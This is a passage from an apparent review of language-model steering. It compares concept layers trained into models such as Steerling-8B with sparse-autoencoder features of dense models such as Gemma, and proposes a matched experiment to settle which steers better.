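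Their only steering evidence is one printed text for each of four hand-labelled units. They added a constant to the unit at every position and had the model continue "Once upon a time". The "science" unit led to a story about scientists, but the "number" unit produced an ungrammatical string of number words, and the "work" unit produced a repetitive passage about engines. Single units can evidently influence the text, but without scores or an SAE for comparison, there is no way to judge whether they steer better than SAE features.

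### The two routes side by side

| | Concept layer trained with the model | SAE features of a dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the concepts | The designer, before training | Nobody in advance; people or a language model name the features later |
| Labels | For the training data, though a language model can supply them | None to train the SAE; some to name and select features |
| Training cost | Pretraining or fine-tuning the whole model | The SAE only, about 12 hours on one processor for a two-billion-parameter model |
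| Existing models | Need fine-tuning or a post-hoc layer | Usable if their internal states are accessible |
| Edit | Set a concept value or add the concept's direction | Clamp a feature or add its direction |
| Predicting the effect | Exact for one step if only a linear layer follows and any residual stays fixed | Direct effect on token scores is calculable; the effect through later layers is not |
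| Coverage | Every listed concept has a unit, though it may respond poorly | Includes unexpected concepts but misses many that users want |
| Side effects | Related concepts can change too, and a side channel can counteract the edit | Overlapping directions change other features; strong edits damage the text |

The concept layer's clearest advantage is that it lets us predict an edit's effect exactly. Madsen and colleagues lose this advantage when they steer Steerling-8B by adding a direction at many layers, which is much like adding an SAE feature.

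### Why published scores cannot settle the matter

The final Steerling-8B base model has a harmonic score of 1.148, compared with 0.546 for the best selection of SAE features in Gemma. But the tests used different prompts and judges, and only the Gemma test also rated instruction-following. The concepts tested in Steerling-8B came from the library it had trained on, while those tested in Gemma came from the labels of SAE features. Steerling-8B's score fell to 0.963 when Madsen and colleagues took the harmonic mean for each text before averaging.

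Dividing each score by the score for prompting would not make the tests comparable either, because prompting was probably a weaker baseline for Steerling-8B than for Gemma. Gemma had been trained to follow instructions, unlike Steerling-8B. Steering scored 88% as high as prompting in Steerling-8B after pretraining, while the selected SAE features scored about half as high as prompting in Gemma.

The model being steered also matters, since a concept that is easy to steer in one model may be hard to steer in another. Kulkarni and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between steering scores in LLaVA and UnCLIP for the 1,329 concepts that had units in both. The two systems use different encoder layers and scoring methods, which may partly explain the low correlation.

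### A matched experiment

There appears to be no published study that steers a model trained with a concept layer and an SAE on a matching dense model under one protocol. Such an experiment would need two language models of the same size, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, one with a concept layer and one without. Madsen and colleagues have already trained small pairs of this kind to measure the layer's cost. The experimenter would add a plain SAE and a supervised SAE to the dense model, then compare these methods:

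| Model | Method | Use of concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| Concept layer | The concept's own direction | During training |
| Concept layer | Difference of means | After training |
| Dense | Difference of means | After training |
| Dense | Plain SAE feature | To select the feature |
| Dense | Supervised SAE feature | To train the SAE |
| Both | Prompting | None |
| Both | Random direction of equal length | None |

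Every method that uses labels should have access to the same labelled texts. Otherwise the concept layer has a large advantage, because Steerling-8B learned from labels for more than a trillion tokens, while the supervised methods in *AxBench* had at most 144 examples per concept. A second round could use new concepts with a few hundred examples each to test how well each method works for unanticipated requests.

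Someone outside the project should choose the concepts before anyone inspects the features. If a method has no unit or feature for a concept, the main score should count that as a failure. A separate score should cover only the concepts the method has.

Each method should get the same number of attempts to find a good edit strength, on prompts not used in the final score. The experimenter should report concept, instruction-following and fluency scores at every strength, because a single setting can favour one method. Judges should not know which method produced a text, and people should check a sample. The experimenter should also measure changes to other concepts and compare the predicted effect of each edit with the actual one. Repeating the procedure with several random starting points would show how much the results depend on chance.

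The table's rows separate explanations that current studies mix together. If a concept's own direction worked better than the difference of means within the same model, the concept layer would provide something that labels alone cannot provide after training. If the difference of means worked equally well in both models, training with a concept layer would not have made the model easier to steer in general. If a supervised SAE on the dense model matched the concept layer, there would be little reason to retrain a model just for steering.

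### The case for each route

The main argument for a concept layer is that the model itself uses the concept directions and can learn to respond to them, whereas different post-hoc methods give different estimates of a direction. After Steerling-8B was briefly trained for steering, adding a direction once at a strength of 1 was enough to activate the concept's unit.

Madsen and colleagues also point out that equally accurate models can work very differently inside. A newly trained dense model therefore needs a new SAE and new feature names, whereas a concept layer can keep the same list of concepts. This is a good argument for concept layers if an organisation trains its own models and knows which concepts it will need to control. However, they go too far in claiming that other existing models cannot be steered without prompts, as the experiments on Gemma and Llama show.

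SAE features are available for existing models, and training an SAE takes far less compute than retraining the model. These features can also provide controls that a designer might not have thought to include, such as those Xie used to trigger step-by-step reasoning. Many features steer badly, but a user can test them and keep the few that work. *Steering LLMs?* found signs that SAEs can be used for steering whether they have many active features or few, so the number may not need to be exactly right. If no feature is suitable, a user can collect labels for the missing concept and train a supervised feature without changing the language model.
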